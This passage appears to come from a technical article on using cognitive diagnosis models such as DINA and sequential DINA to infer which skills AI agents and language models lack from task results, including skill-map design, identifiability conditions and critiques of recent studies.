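Suppose an agent has a mastery score of 0.3 for setup and 0.8 for statistics, and it succeeds 90% of the time when it has the skills a task needs and 5% of the time when it doesn't. It has both skills available on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of full tasks, so its chance of success is 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.76 × 0.05 = 25%. If the setup is done for it, it needs only statistics, and its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%.

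Shang and colleagues fitted the models to real answers from 536 pupils on 20 fraction problems and 2,922 people on 28 grammar questions. The partial-mastery model fitted both datasets better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also gave more sensible estimates for the odd grammar question, where the chance of a correct answer rose from 54% with neither skill to 76% with only the first.

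The error rates generally fell too. One fraction problem requires only the skill of separating a whole number from a fraction. Pupils without that skill had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly under DINA, compared with 8% under the partial-mastery version. Many of the correct answers that DINA treated as guesses may therefore have come from pupils who had partly learned the skill. Five of the eight fraction skills, however, looked close to all or nothing.

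For agents, a middling mastery score can also mean that the skill is too broadly defined. An agent that always resolves conflicts between Python packages but never between graphics drivers would score about 0.5 on "setup" if half the tasks were of each kind. It would be better for a developer to split "setup" into two skills than to conclude that the agent has partly mastered it.

### Telling every profile apart

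Some sets of tasks can't separate certain profiles, no matter how many agents take them. To find these profiles, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2018), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, work out the results that each profile would produce without slips or guesses. If two profiles would produce the same results on every task, DINA gives them the same chances of success everywhere, and the data can never favour one over the other. For the repository example, with 1 for success:

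| Profile | Full task | Setup-only task | Statistics-only task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setup only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistics only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither skill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full task only distinguishes agents that have both skills from agents that lack at least one. With the starting probabilities used earlier, even a thousand failures on it could not raise the probability that statistics is missing above two-thirds. Adding setup-only tasks identifies the agents that have only the setup skill, but the last two rows still match because an agent that can't install software scores zero on both kinds of task, whether or not it knows statistics.

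Any conclusion about whether that agent knows statistics then comes from the starting assumptions. In the worked example, the two failures left a 52% chance that statistics was missing because the calculation had started at 50%. If the evaluator had started by assuming that 90% of agents know statistics, the same two failures would have given 11%. Fang and colleagues warn that Bayesian methods can mislead in this way, because the software still returns a probability when the data contain no relevant information.

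A skill map is complete if it can distinguish every skill profile from every other. Under DINA, this means each skill needs at least one task that requires only that skill. The repository team therefore needs a setup-only task and a statistics-only task, and no number of full tasks can replace either one.

The fraction test fails this requirement badly. Of the eight skills in its map, only two are ever tested alone. One of those two, subtracting numerators, is necessary for 19 of the 20 problems. If a pupil can't do it, the test gives information about only one other skill, the one that the remaining problem requires. DINA analyses of these data have often classified pupils who got every problem wrong as having most of the skills. Zhang and colleagues point out that either a poor model or the structure of the test can cause such a result.

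Complete maps are often impractical, so Zhang and colleagues propose reporting, for each skill, the proportion of test-takers whose mastery the test can determine. For an agent stuck at installation, the report should list statistics skill as "undetermined".

G-DINA allows one skill to help even when another is missing, and Shang and colleagues note that a map can be incomplete under DINA but complete under G-DINA. With a strict gate, however, the gain from statistics alone is zero, so G-DINA reduces to DINA and doesn't help.

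### Estimating the error rates as well

The worked example took the slip and guess rates as known. Usually an analyst must estimate them from the same results, together with the proportion of test-takers who have each profile. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability of the DINA Model*, proved exactly when unlimited data would determine all these numbers. The skill map must meet three conditions:

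- It is complete.
- At least three tasks require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill task for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in what remains of the map.

Identical columns mean that every remaining task requires either both skills or neither, so those tasks can't show a difference between the two.

A natural design for the repository team, with one setup-only task, one statistics-only task and eight full tasks, breaks the last condition. The map is complete, and nine tasks require each skill. But the full tasks only separate agents with both skills from the rest, so all other information about the rest must come from the two single-skill tasks. Those two tasks give only four equations, one for each combination of results, for five unknowns (two guess rates and the proportions of three profiles).

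Gu and Xu simulated this design with 100,000 test-takers and a true guess rate of 20% on every task. One set of estimates gave guess rates of 19.9% and 20.1% for the two single-skill tasks. Another gave 32.1% and 4.6%, with slightly different profile proportions, and fitted the data exactly as well. The choice between them affects the diagnosis because a pass is much stronger evidence of a skill when the guess rate is 4.6% than when it is 20%.

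With two skills, the smallest design that works has five tasks:

| Setup-only tasks | Statistics-only tasks | Full tasks | What the results can determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any number | Whether an agent has both skills, if the error rates are known |
| 1 | 0 | Any number | Also whether it has the setup skill |
| 1 | 1 | Any number | Every profile, but only if the error rates are known |
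| 2 | 2 | 1 | Every profile, the error rates and the proportions |

These conditions assume unlimited data from many independent test-takers, so a design that meets them can still give poor estimates for a dozen agents. They also assume separate tasks, each scored pass or fail, so stages of a single task that an agent must complete in order need a different analysis.

### Slips and guesses in an agent that can run again

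In the model, "slip" and "guess" are only error rates, though the names suggest carelessness and luck. Junker and Sijtsma warn that actual slipping and guessing may be the least important causes of unexpected results. Other possible causes are a badly worded task, an error in the skill map, or a test-taker who uses another strategy. For example, if a repository contains a ready-made image with all the libraries installed, an agent that can't resolve version conflicts may succeed every time. DINA would count each success as a guess, but the error is in the map, which lists a skill that the task doesn't require.

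An evaluator can study an agent's slips directly by rerunning it on the same task, which is hard with a pupil who remembers the question. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026). The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

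A single slip rate for all tasks doesn't fit these results well. If the agent had the skills for 78% of the tasks and slipped on 7.4% of its attempts at them, it would solve about 36% of all tasks ten times out of ten, which matches the observed share. But it would also succeed in about 72% of all runs, whereas it succeeded in only 57.6% in the study's three-run baseline. The agent must slip rarely on some tasks and most of the time on others. It is strange to say that it has the skills for the second group but slipped, and partial mastery may be a better description.

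Some of the inconsistency comes from how the tasks are worded. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria explicitly, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Randomness in the model's outputs also explains only part of the inconsistency. With the sampling temperature at zero, the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of runs but solved only 20.5% of the tasks in all three runs.

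Repeated failures on one task can also make a diagnosis look more certain than it is. Under DINA with the usual error rates, ten failures on a setup-only task make it practically certain that the setup skill is missing. Now allow a 5% chance that the task is broken and nobody can pass it:

| Failures in a row | Chance that the setup skill is missing | Chance that the task is broken |
|---|---|---|
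| 1 | 87% | 9% |
| 10 | 93% | 15% |
| 100 | 53% | 95% |

After a hundred failures on the same task, the best explanation is that the task is broken, because even an agent without the skill should have passed about five times by luck. The estimated probability that the agent has the setup skill then returns almost to its original 50%. This agrees with Anthropic's advice to suspect the task before the agent when all 100 runs fail. Ten failures on ten different setup tasks would be much better evidence that the agent lacks the skill, since it is unlikely that all ten tasks are broken.

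Repeated runs of one model also cannot replace a population of test-takers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that repeated answers from one model may be independent draws from that model, but rejects treating them like answers from different people. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends either averaging the runs for each model or using statistical methods that account for runs being grouped by model.

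In DINA, the mistake affects the error rates. A hundred runs of one agent share one skill profile, so they can't show how common the other profiles are. Suppose the agent passes a setup task in 40 of those runs. It may have the skill and slip 60% of the time, or lack the skill and succeed by luck 40% of the time. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the pass rate but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. Results from other agents would help. If some of them pass the same task 95% of the time and the rest about 40%, this agent probably belongs with those that lack the skill.

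An analyst with only one agent has to assume the error rates. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed both slip and guess at 0.1 when they used DINA to find weak skills in one language model at a time. They describe the resulting scores as a heuristic for choosing training data, not as calibrated measurements. The assumed values matter when there are few tasks. After the first two failures in the repository example, the chance that the setup skill is missing is 94.5% with a slip of 0.1 and 83% with a slip of 0.3.

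## Building the skill map and fitting it to language models

Every diagnosis with DINA so far has taken the skill map as given. That is reasonable for the repository team, which has a handful of tasks and knows which skills each one requires. But someone diagnosing language models from existing benchmarks has hundreds or thousands of questions, most of them written without a skill map in mind.

### Four ways to build a map

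The traditional way to build a skill map is to ask experts. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, took 70 concepts, such as leases and debt restructuring, from the syllabus of China's exam for certified public accountants. Three people with finance expertise wrote three questions per concept, 210 in all, and the two who hadn't written a question reviewed it. Their agreement on which concept a question tests was 0.937 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Writing questions for each concept also guarantees that every concept is tested. When the same experts labelled 101 accounting questions from an existing benchmark, they found only 38 of the 70 concepts, one of which came up 13 times.

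Language models can do the labelling faster. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 9,523 questions from five benchmarks and asked which specific skills each requires. They then grouped its 13,276 different descriptions by meaning into 100 skills. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches for mathematics. A language model proposed abilities, experts revised the list to 35, and the model then labelled every question while experts checked a 10% sample. Of the 35 abilities, 22 are areas of knowledge, such as probability, and 13 are kinds of thinking, such as diagnosing errors.

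A third method groups the questions themselves. Liu and colleagues turned 903 hard competition problems and their solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. They then sorted the problems into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as a skill, so every problem started with exactly one skill.

The fourth method estimates the map from the responses, changing an entry when that makes the map fit the pattern of successes and failures better. Liu and colleagues also did this, starting from their text clusters.

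| Study | Language models | Questions | Skills | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Text clusters, revised from responses |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | Language model labels, then clustered |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | Language model labels with expert review |

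The studies also use different statistical models. Liu and colleagues fit DINA. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same neural version of multidimensional IRT as Arda and colleagues. It gives each language model a mastery score between 0 and 1 for every skill. A small network compares these scores with the question's difficulty on the skills it requires, and more mastery can never lower the predicted chance of success. Kuang and colleagues give every question, concept and language model a short list of non-negative numbers. They choose the numbers so that combining the lists for questions and language models reproduces the responses, and combining the lists for questions and concepts reproduces the skill map. Combining the lists for language models and concepts then gives the mastery scores.

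### How a wrong entry distorts a diagnosis

Suppose the repository team overlooks a missing package when it prepares its statistics-only task. The map then has a zero under setup for that task where it should have a one. The agent that failed the full task and the setup-only task fails this one too. With the error rates and starting probabilities used earlier, the team's map gives a 91% chance that the agent lacks the statistics skill. The correct map gives 52%, because an agent that can't install software would have failed all three tasks whether or not it had the statistics skill.

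A one that should be a zero has the opposite effect. If the map lists setup as a required skill for a repository that comes already installed, a single success lowers the chance that the agent lacks that skill from 50% to 10%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

Fitted error rates can reveal such mistakes. If the four profiles are equally common, half the agents that know statistics lack the setup skill. These agents succeed on the task with the missing package 5% of the time instead of 90%. Agents that know statistics then average 47.5% on that task, so the fit would suggest a slip rate of about 52%, although the true rate is 10%. A surprisingly high slip rate therefore suggests a missing entry, and a high guess rate suggests an unnecessary one, though a very hard or very easy question can have the same effect.

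Human checks of a map tend to catch only unnecessary entries. Arda and colleagues asked three engineers whether 780 questions really required the skill listed for them, and a majority said yes for 83.6%. Nobody looked for required skills missing from the map, which is the kind of error that misled the repository team. The researchers also tested, on 2,470 questions, whether the labels changed when the labelling model saw a worked solution. The overlap in wording between labels made with and without the solution was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs without it. Some of the difference is rephrasing, which the clustering would remove, but seeing a solution evidently also changes which skills the model lists.

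Even a correct map doesn't show how the skills combine. Two questions in the same study have two skills each:

| Question | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a series of book trades | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Following writing instructions | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The figures are success rates for language models with each estimated skill profile. The first question roughly follows the conjunctive rule, but one skill is enough to answer the second. DINA would therefore be the wrong model for the second question even if the skill map were perfect.

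### Estimating the map from the responses

Gu and Xu (2018) proved in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* that the three conditions from the previous section (a complete map, at least three tasks per skill and distinct remaining columns) are also necessary and sufficient to determine the map itself. As few as 12 tasks can be enough to determine a map of eight skills, where older results required 17.

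Recovering the skill map from responses requires some tasks that test a single skill. If every task in a benchmark requires both setup and statistics, a map that lists only setup fits the results exactly as well as one that lists both.

DINA does not always need three questions per skill. With two setup-only and two statistics-only tasks, the data usually determine everything if the two skills are correlated among the agents tested. If agents with the setup skill are just as likely as others to know statistics, infinitely many sets of error rates and proportions fit equally well. G-DINA with an unknown map always needs at least three questions per skill.

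The proof assumes local independence and that every possible profile occurs among the test-takers. It determines the columns of the map only up to their order, so the responses can show that some questions require the same skill but cannot show which skill it is.

Liu and colleagues had too many skills for the usual fitting methods, which add up the probabilities of every profile. With 28 skills there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Their method instead repeats three steps:

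1. For each language model and skill, compare how well the responses fit with and without the skill, and mark it as present or absent at random, with the odds that this comparison gives.
2. Do the same for every entry in the map, but add a preference for the entry suggested by the text clusters.
3. Recalculate each question's slip and guess rates from the new profiles and map, and average them with the values from earlier rounds.

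The second step favors the text-based entries by using a prior that gives each one a 90% chance of being right. For example, one question asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. Its cluster listed only "range of functions", and "solve equations", which the solution involves, was added based on the responses. Only language models that have the first skill but lack the second provide evidence for or against such a change, because the two versions of the map make the same prediction for all the others.

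Suppose there are 20 of them, and 17 fail the question while 3 succeed. With a slip rate of 0.5 and a guess rate of 0.15, each failure adds ln(0.85/0.5) = 0.53 to the evidence for the new entry, and each success adds ln(0.15/0.5) = −1.20. The total is 5.4, and the prior subtracts ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. That leaves 3.2, or a 96% chance that the question requires the second skill. The prior cancels out only about four failures, so with thousands of language models the responses can easily override the text.

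In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 questions and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly but only about 60% of complete profiles. Increasing the number of language models from 1,000 to 3,000 made almost no difference to the share of correct profiles, while doubling the number of questions raised it to 94%.

The real data are noisier than that. The average guess rate was 15%, but the average slip rate was about 50%, so a language model that supposedly has every required skill fails about half the questions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, but missing entries in the map would have the same effect, as would skills too broad to be simply present or absent. A single answer is weak evidence at these rates. One failure on a question that requires a single skill raises the chance that the skill is missing from 50%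 to only 63%, compared with 90% at the error rates in the repository example.

A theorem also shows that the method finds the right map and profiles as the data grow. But it assumes that all 268 million possible profiles occur among the language models, and there were only 2,765 models.

### Skill names assigned before or after the fact

Developers may use a skill's name to decide what to train, so the name has to be accurate. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro name each cluster from its questions, and the responses then changed which questions belonged to it. Some names already fitted poorly. The "triangle inequality" cluster includes a problem about the areas of rings between circles and another about a rope wound around a pole. A developer who trained a language model on triangle inequalities because it scored low on that skill might see little improvement.

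The revised map also adds "game theory with integers" to a question about the sum of the odd numbers between 500 and 700, which Liu and colleagues call noise. But they call it a "sophisticated refinement" when the map adds "circles and angles" to a question about applying a function 2,005 times, because that function is mathematically related to doubling an angle. They may be right, but someone looking for a connection afterwards can justify nearly any label.

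A blind check avoids this problem. Kuang and colleagues gave six questions to five auditing experts without showing them the original labels. Four assigned the same concepts as the map, and the fifth differed on two questions. Running the same check on a sample of revised entries would show how many of the 28 names still describe their questions.

### What a profile adds to a total score

Liu and colleagues averaged each language model's 28 mastery scores and compared the averages with the models' plain accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.96, which they treat as support for the mastery estimates. It does suggest that nothing went badly wrong in the fit, but any sensible average of skills should correlate with accuracy, and averaging removes the differences between skills that the profile is supposed to reveal.

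Those differences look plausible. Average mastery ranged from 0.31 for modular arithmetic to 0.50 for problems with integer constraints. Language models built on DeepSeek scored 0.58 on common divisors but only 0.20 on vector operations, while those built on Qwen were strong on nearly every skill. To show that such a profile adds something, researchers would have to use it to predict results that total accuracy doesn't, such as which of two equally accurate language models will do better on new questions about vectors. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

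Arda and colleagues do. For each skill, they measured how well mastery predicts accuracy on held-out questions after removing what a simpler score already explains. They also repeated the first two comparisons with the skill labels of the held-out questions shuffled within each benchmark. These are the average correlations that remained:

| Simpler score removed | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
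|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The profile contains more information than the total score, but much of the extra information is about which benchmarks a language model does well on, since 0.22 remains even when the labels are wrong. The profile adds almost nothing to the 38 subtask averages, which anyone can calculate without a skill map or a statistical model.

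The profiles are at least reproducible. When Arda and colleagues trained their model five times from different random starting points, the scores for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average. The correlation was about zero for IRTNet, which uses unnamed abilities, and at most 0.43 after aligning the runs. The fixed map keeps the skills consistent across runs. However, all five runs used the same map, so an error in it would affect all of them.

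The profile was worse than a single ability score at predicting individual answers. On new combinations of known questions and known language models, the two-parameter IRT model had an AUC of 0.862 and the 100-skill model had 0.817. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because IRT estimates each question's difficulty from the responses, whereas Arda and colleagues estimate it from the question's text so that they can handle new questions. Still, the result is no evidence that 100 skills predict answers better than one ability score.

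They also tested 200 language models left out of training. Predicting from the average profile, without any answers from the language model being tested, gave an AUC of 0.682. Using its answers to all 7,618 available questions raised the AUC to only 0.693. Most of the predictive power at this level comes from knowing which questions are hard for language models in general.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang and colleagues used a 35-ability model to predict answers to unseen questions. Its average AUC was above 0.8 within a benchmark and at least 0.77 between benchmarks, against 0.50 for a model with one ability. This comparison calls for caution because the 0.50 was inevitable. They gave every unseen question the same difficulty, so a single ability predicts the same chance of success on all of them and can't rank them. The 35-ability model can rank them because the map shows which questions require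 skills that are hard for most language models. Using the average profile of the 41 language models as the baseline would show how much of the improvement comes from the individual profiles.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ability estimates from different benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks, and the median correlation over all pairs was 0.66. A strong language model tends to score well on every ability in every benchmark, which would produce much of this agreement. Unlike Arda and colleagues, they didn't remove overall accuracy before comparing the estimates.

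The 93.8% accuracy that Kuang and colleagues report is even weaker evidence, because it measures how well the fitted numbers reproduce the responses used to fit them. In their main example, the method found that Claude 3.5 had not mastered two concepts. Claude had answered all six questions on those concepts incorrectly, so counting wrong answers would have given the same diagnosis.

Counting correct answers sometimes ranks models differently from the fitted profiles. GLM4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and one version of Doubao answered 84%, but the profiles put GLM4 at 40 mastered concepts, more than any other language model, and Doubao at only 34. GLM4's knowledge may be unusually uneven, or three questions per concept may be too few for a reliable estimate. New questions on the disputed concepts could show which explanation is right. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens, so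 models may have failed some calculation questions because they had too little room to work out the answer.

### Choosing a language model and testing new benchmarks

Profiles can still be useful for decisions. Arda and colleagues used theirs to choose, for each of 1,905 held-out questions, the language model most likely to answer correctly. This got 65.7% of the questions right, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single language model and 62.1% for choosing by success on the ten most similar training questions. When they instead chose the cheapest language model with a predicted chance of success above 80%, they matched the strongest model's accuracy at a quarter of its computing cost. They didn't test picking the best language model for each subtask, which would be the natural comparison because the profiles follow subtask accuracy so closely.

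Arda and colleagues also compared 81 language models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Of the 100 skills, 14 differed significantly. Most of the gains were in skills that involve following instructions, which is encouraging because that is where the profile should change.

The results were much worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers retrained the statistical model without two of the five benchmarks, then used it to choose language models for questions from those two. On MuSR, which contains reasoning puzzles similar to some in the training data, it did about as well as the strongest single language model (47.0% against 46.7%). On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, its choices were right 41.0% of the time, compared with 43.7% for random choices and 73.1% for the strongest language model. Fourteen of IFEval's 62 skills had no training questions,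 but most of its questions required only skills that did, so a shared skill name was evidently not enough to make the diagnosis carry over.

### Thousands of language models with few parents

Many of the language models in the two largest studies are fine-tuned versions of the same few models, such as Llama and Qwen, so they share many strengths and errors. Thousands of them therefore provide less evidence than thousands of separately trained models would.

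This affects the estimated map. In the worked example, 17 failures and 3 successes gave a 96% chance that a question required a second skill. If all 17 failures came from versions of one parent and we count them as a single failure, the evidence becomes 0.53 − 3.6 − 2.2 = −5.3, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. Fine-tuned versions aren't exact copies, so the right figure is somewhere between 0.5% and 96%. Liu and colleagues know each language model's parent and use this to compare families, but they don't correct the fit for shared parentage.

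Filtering can also distort comparisons between model families. In the study, LLaMA-2 models had an average accuracy of 28.5%, while the later LLaMA-3 models had 12% to 16%. But the researchers had removed every language model with an accuracy below 5% before the analysis. If that eliminated most of the weaker LLaMA-2 models, the remaining ones would be an unusually strong group.

Shared parents also make tests on "new" language models too easy, because a held-out model may have close relatives in the training data. Leaving out whole families would be a stricter test, and results from Arda and colleagues give some idea of how it might turn out. They searched five families separately for links between skills, where models with the rarer skill usually have the more common one too. Any two families shared only 9% to 31% of the links found in either.

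### From single questions to agent tasks

All four studies use separate questions, so a language model can attempt each one regardless of what happened on the others. The methods for labelling questions by skill will work for agent tasks, but the instruction alone is a poor guide to what an agent must do. A labeller who reads "reproduce the regression in this repository" will list statistics and may never learn of the version conflict. Reference solutions and records of successful runs are better sources, although an agent may complete the task in a way that needs different skills.

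Correcting the map from responses is much harder with agents because there are so few of them, so the labels have to be right from the start. CWE-bench had eleven agents and DeployBench had five. Four skills allow 16 profiles, more than eleven agents could display. Agents that share a language model are also related in the same way as fine-tuned versions of one parent.

Agent runs are expensive, so it would be useful to choose each task adaptively, based on the results so far. Arda and colleagues did this with questions for language models, and 20 questions chosen this way estimated benchmark scores as accurately as 100 random ones. But their method relied on question difficulties and typical profiles learned from 3,048 other language models, and no comparable collection of agents exists.

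Gates also make it risky to infer from results that one skill is a prerequisite for another. In the SkillEval data, 52 of the 55 language models that could do dice-roll combinatorics also knew the divisibility rules for factorials, while only 52 of the 167 that knew those rules could do the combinatorics. Arda and colleagues warn that such a pattern doesn't show that one skill must come first. If every statistics task begins with an installation, only agents that can install software can demonstrate statistical skill. Installing software would then look like a perfect prerequisite for statistics even if the two skills were unrelated.

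Scoring each stage separately doesn't solve this. The installation stage requires only the setup skill, but the statistics stage requires both setup and statistics. A map estimated from the responses would correctly put a one under both skills for the statistics stage. The map would be accurate but incomplete, because no row would require statistics alone.

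## Tasks solved in steps and what an early stop cannot reveal

Sequential models give the chance of success at each step only for test-takers who have reached it, so in the skill map, the statistics step of the repository task needs a 1 only under statistics, not setup. These models also use the point at which a run stopped, which an end-to-end score omits.

### Chances that depend on reaching the step

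Molenaar considered the first version of such a model in 1983. *Sequential Item Response Models with an Ordered Response* (Tutz, 1990) named it and gave it a parametric form. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (Tutz, 2020) illustrates it with the problem (√49 − 9)³. A pupil must find that √49 = 7, then that 7 − 9 = −2, and then that (−2)³ = −8. A pupil who can't find the square root never gets to the subtraction.

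The model applies the Rasch formula to each step, but only for people who have completed all the earlier ones:

Fᵣ = P(pass step r, having reached it) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − bᵣ))

Someone who stops after r steps has passed r of them and failed the next, so the chances multiply:

P(stop after exactly r steps) = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fᵣ × (1 − Fᵣ₊₁)

Suppose an agent has an ability of 1, and the repository task has a setup step of difficulty 2 and a statistics step of difficulty 0. The agent has a 27% chance of passing setup and, if it does, a 73% chance of passing statistics.

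| Result | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at setup | 1 − 0.27 | 73% |
| Passes setup, stops at statistics | 0.27 × 0.27 | 7% |
| Completes the task | 0.27 × 0.73 | 20% |

A later step can be easier than an earlier one, as statistics is here and subtraction is in Tutz's example. Two other common models for partly completed tasks measure difficulty differently. The graded response model assigns a difficulty to reaching each level at all, so a later level can never be easier. It would rate completing this task at 2.4 for our agent, which doesn't show how easy the statistics step is. The partial credit model compares each level only with the next one. It would compare the 73% of runs that stop at setup with the 7% that stop at statistics, and leave out the 20% that passed both steps. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (Tutz, 2019) identifies the sequential model as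 the one that describes people working through steps in order.

The basic sequential model still assumes that each test-taker uses a single ability at every step, so a failure at setup lowers the estimate for statistics. Suppose half of all agents have an ability of 1 and half have −1, and both steps have a difficulty of 0. Before the run, an unknown agent has a 50% chance of passing the statistics step. If it fails at setup, the estimate falls to 39%, although it never attempted any statistics.

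### A row in the skill map for every step

Ma and de la Torre's sequential diagnosis model, published in 2016, replaces the single ability with a skill profile. Lin and Xu (2023), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models*, analyse its DINA version, in which every step has its own row in the skill map and its own slip and guess rates. The row lists the skills that the step requires of someone who has already completed the earlier steps. As in ordinary DINA, the chance cₗ of passing step l is 1 − sₗ for an agent with every skill in that row and gₗ for any other. The stopping formula is then the same as before:

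P(stop after exactly r steps) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cᵣ × (1 − cᵣ₊₁)

This solves the local independence problem caused by entering the stages as separate items. The model still treats separate tasks as independent among agents with the same profile, but it assigns zero probability to an agent failing the installation and passing the statistics, which is impossible.

In the repository task, the setup row is (1, 0) and the statistics row is (0, 1). With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.05 at each step, the four profiles give these chances:

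| Profile | Stops at setup | Stops at statistics | Completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Setup only | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Statistics only | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Neither skill | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |

If the profiles are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives these diagnoses:

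| What the evaluator knows | Chance that setup is missing | Chance that statistics is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The run failed somewhere | 63% | 63% |
| It stopped at setup | 90% | 50% |
| It stopped at statistics | 5% | 90% |
| It completed the task | 5% | 5% |

With only the end-to-end score, the evaluator would suspect both skills equally. With the step record, the evaluator suspects setup more and returns the probability that the agent lacks statistics to its starting value of 50%. Knowing statistics doesn't affect an agent's chance of stopping at setup, so a stop there can't be evidence about statistics. A stop at the second step is much more informative, because the agent can probably do the setup and has failed at something else.

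### Borrowing evidence from other agents

The 50% depends on the two skills being independent among agents. They may well not be, since a stronger language model tends to be better at most things. Suppose 40% of agents have both skills, 40% have neither, and 10% have each skill alone. A stop at setup still gives a 90% chance that setup is missing, but the chance that statistics is missing rises to

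(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39 / 0.525 = 74%

The whole increase comes from the correlation between the two skills in other agents, because the run is no more informative than before. The run shows that the agent probably lacks setup, and in this population 80% of the agents that lack setup also lack statistics, compared with 20% of those that have setup. Weighting these figures by the 90.5% and 9.5% chances that the agent lacks or has setup, respectively, gives the same 74%.

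A different population would give a different answer for the same run:

| Population | Both | Setup only | Statistics only | Neither | Chance that statistics is missing after a stop at setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent skills | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Skills that go together | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 74% |
| Specialised agents | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 26% |

Repeating the run adds little. In the population where the skills go together, a second stop at setup raises the probability that the agent lacks the statistics skill from 74% to 79%, and further stops can't raise it above 80%. After enough stops, the evaluator is practically certain that the agent lacks the setup skill, but can estimate whether it has the statistics skill only from how common that skill is among agents that lack setup.

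Borrowing evidence in this way is reasonable for deciding what to test next, but it is a poor basis for judging an agent that differs from the rest of the population, such as a language model trained specially for statistics and run in a scaffold with no package manager.

### What unlimited step records can determine

The evaluator also needs a source for the 40% and 10% figures. If every task starts with an installation, even an unlimited number of step records may not provide them.

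Lin and Xu study when the results determine all the parameters of sequential DINA, which are the slip and guess rates of every step and the proportion of agents with each profile. Strict identifiability means that the results do so for every permitted set of values, including guess rates of zero. Lin and Xu prove that this requires each skill to have at least one task whose first step requires only that skill. A later step doesn't count, even if its row lists only one skill. The corresponding condition for ordinary pass-or-fail tasks is completeness.

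Suppose that no task starts with a step that requires statistics alone, and that the guess rate of every first step is zero. Then an agent with only the statistics skill fails every first step, as does an agent with no skills. Both score zero on every task, so we can't tell from their scores how many agents there are of each kind.

The following two populations show what this means for the repository task. The setup step has a guess rate of zero, and the other error rates are unchanged.

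| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 40% | 40% |
| Setup only | 10% | 10% |
| Statistics only | 10% | 40% |
| Neither skill | 40% | 10% |
| Runs that stop at setup | 55% | 55% |
| Runs that stop at statistics | 12% | 12% |
| Runs that complete the task | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that statistics is missing after a stop at setup | 75% | 20% |

The two populations produce identical results, so no amount of data from this task can distinguish them. Yet they lead to opposite conclusions about an agent that stops at setup. The data show that 50% of agents lack the setup skill, but not how those agents divide between "statistics only" and "neither".

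Lin and Xu also prove that the three conditions Gu and Xu found for ordinary DINA (a complete map, at least three tasks per skill and distinct remaining columns) are sufficient here if the first steps alone meet them. The first steps then behave like pass-or-fail tasks, so their results determine the proportions and the first steps' error rates. The later steps' error rates can then be determined without further conditions.

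The first steps alone don't always have to provide three tasks per skill and distinct columns, because later steps can sometimes supply what is missing. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, four tasks have two steps each. Two tasks start with one skill and end with the other, and the other two reverse the order. Each skill occurs in only two first steps, but the results determine every parameter. Each skill must still occur in at least three steps, spread over at least two tasks.

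### When lucky passes help

A first step that requires only one skill is not always needed if every guess rate is above zero. In Lin and Xu's six-task example, no first step requires the second skill alone, but the parameters are still identifiable when the guess rates meet this condition.

With a guess rate of 5% at setup, an agent that lacks the setup skill sometimes gets through by luck, and its results at the next step then show whether it knows statistics. In a thousand runs of the repository task, an agent with only the statistics skill would succeed about 45 times, and an agent with neither skill two or three times.

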